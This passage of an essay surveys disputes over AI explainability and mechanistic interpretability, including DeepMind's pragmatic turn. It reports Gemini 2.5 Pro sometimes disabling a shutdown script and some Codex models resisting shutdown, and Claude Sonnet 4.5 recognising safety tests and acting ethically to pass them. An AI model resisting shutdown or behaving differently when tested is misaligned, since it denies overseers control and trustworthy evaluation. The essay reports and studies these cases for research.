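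A single explanation can sometimes do both jobs, as when Herbert has to question the system's recommendation before he can justify his own decision. But the two cultures reward different qualities. The heat map highlighting a hospital's watermark would not justify a diagnosis to a radiologist, but it is what a developer looking for faults needs. Researchers who aim to reassure users have an incentive to make explanations plausible, but finding a fault requires explanations that are faithful.

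Hullman's demand for a named task is also harder to meet when a developer is questioning a model, because the developer may not know what fault to look for. Researchers can partly meet it by planting a fault in a model and testing whether colleagues who don't know about the fault can find it.

### The dispute over neural networks' internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the weights and internal activity of neural networks. Many hoped to reverse-engineer the networks, that is, to explain nearly everything they compute. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from this goal and would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks.

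The team was disappointed with how little progress ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own, had made. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone was testing them.

Its leading example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent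 years working on, did no better.

Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team got them to approximate a model's activity more closely, but didn't know what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. Tests on specific tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

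In a third case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always allowed it. They got a useful explanation without studying the model's internals. But other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation did not apply to every model.

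Proxy tasks can stop reflecting the real problem they stand for. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy could fail and replacing it when it does. But researchers need some independent knowledge of the real problem to notice the failure. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, the proxy task did not reveal a difference in overreliance.

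The Claude example has a similar weakness. The subtracted pattern might have included concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team acknowledges this possibility but doubts that it happened. Ruling it out would require knowing more about what the pattern represents, so the team's partial understanding let them change the model's behaviour but not fully interpret the change.

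One commenter on the announcement defended deeper understanding by arguing that people can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had pursued only what would be useful within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team expects that too many will do so because they enjoy it, and recommends checking for progress after about two weeks.

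Leo Gao of OpenAI made the other argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month: knowing a model's mechanism can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to. Researchers who know why a safety method works can also better judge whether it will work on a different system. This repeats the argument about untested situations, which is stronger because models may recognise when they are being tested.

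It is unclear whether anyone can achieve that depth of understanding. *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, presents neural networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet interpreted, while the largest models have billions or more. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out eventual success, but it wants ambitious projects to show results on tasks too. Such tasks can test understanding itself, for example when researchers try to find a goal that others have hidden in a model.

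Reading the model's written reasoning solved the Gemini case, but the UK AI Security Institute has since warned that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. If this continues, some of the simplest methods will become less useful, and even researchers who take the pragmatic approach may need to know more about models' internals.

### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments could show whether explanations improve decisions more than Krishnan's alternatives do, and whether people who understand a model cope better when conditions change. Other factual questions are whether near-complete reverse-engineering is possible and whether success on today's proxy tasks predicts success with future models, though researchers may not be able to answer the last one until those models exist.

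Graff's dispute with Baum and colleagues is harder to classify. They could agree on everything a model computes and still disagree about whether the model has reasons, because they disagree about what a reason is.

Other disagreements are about values and would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Two lending systems could make identical decisions, correct the same mistakes and leave everyone equally well off, while only one gives refused applicants an accurate explanation. Someone who cares only about outcomes would have no reason to prefer that one. Buijsman describes several philosophers who would prefer it, because they think people should be able to speak up for themselves, direct their own lives and hold those in power to account. People can disagree in the same way about whether a scientist should value understanding a protein beyond any treatment it leads to.

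What people give up by acting on these values still depends on the facts. Given the risks in Boge's surgery example, patients who insist on a surgeon who can answer their questions accept 13 more deaths per 100 operations.
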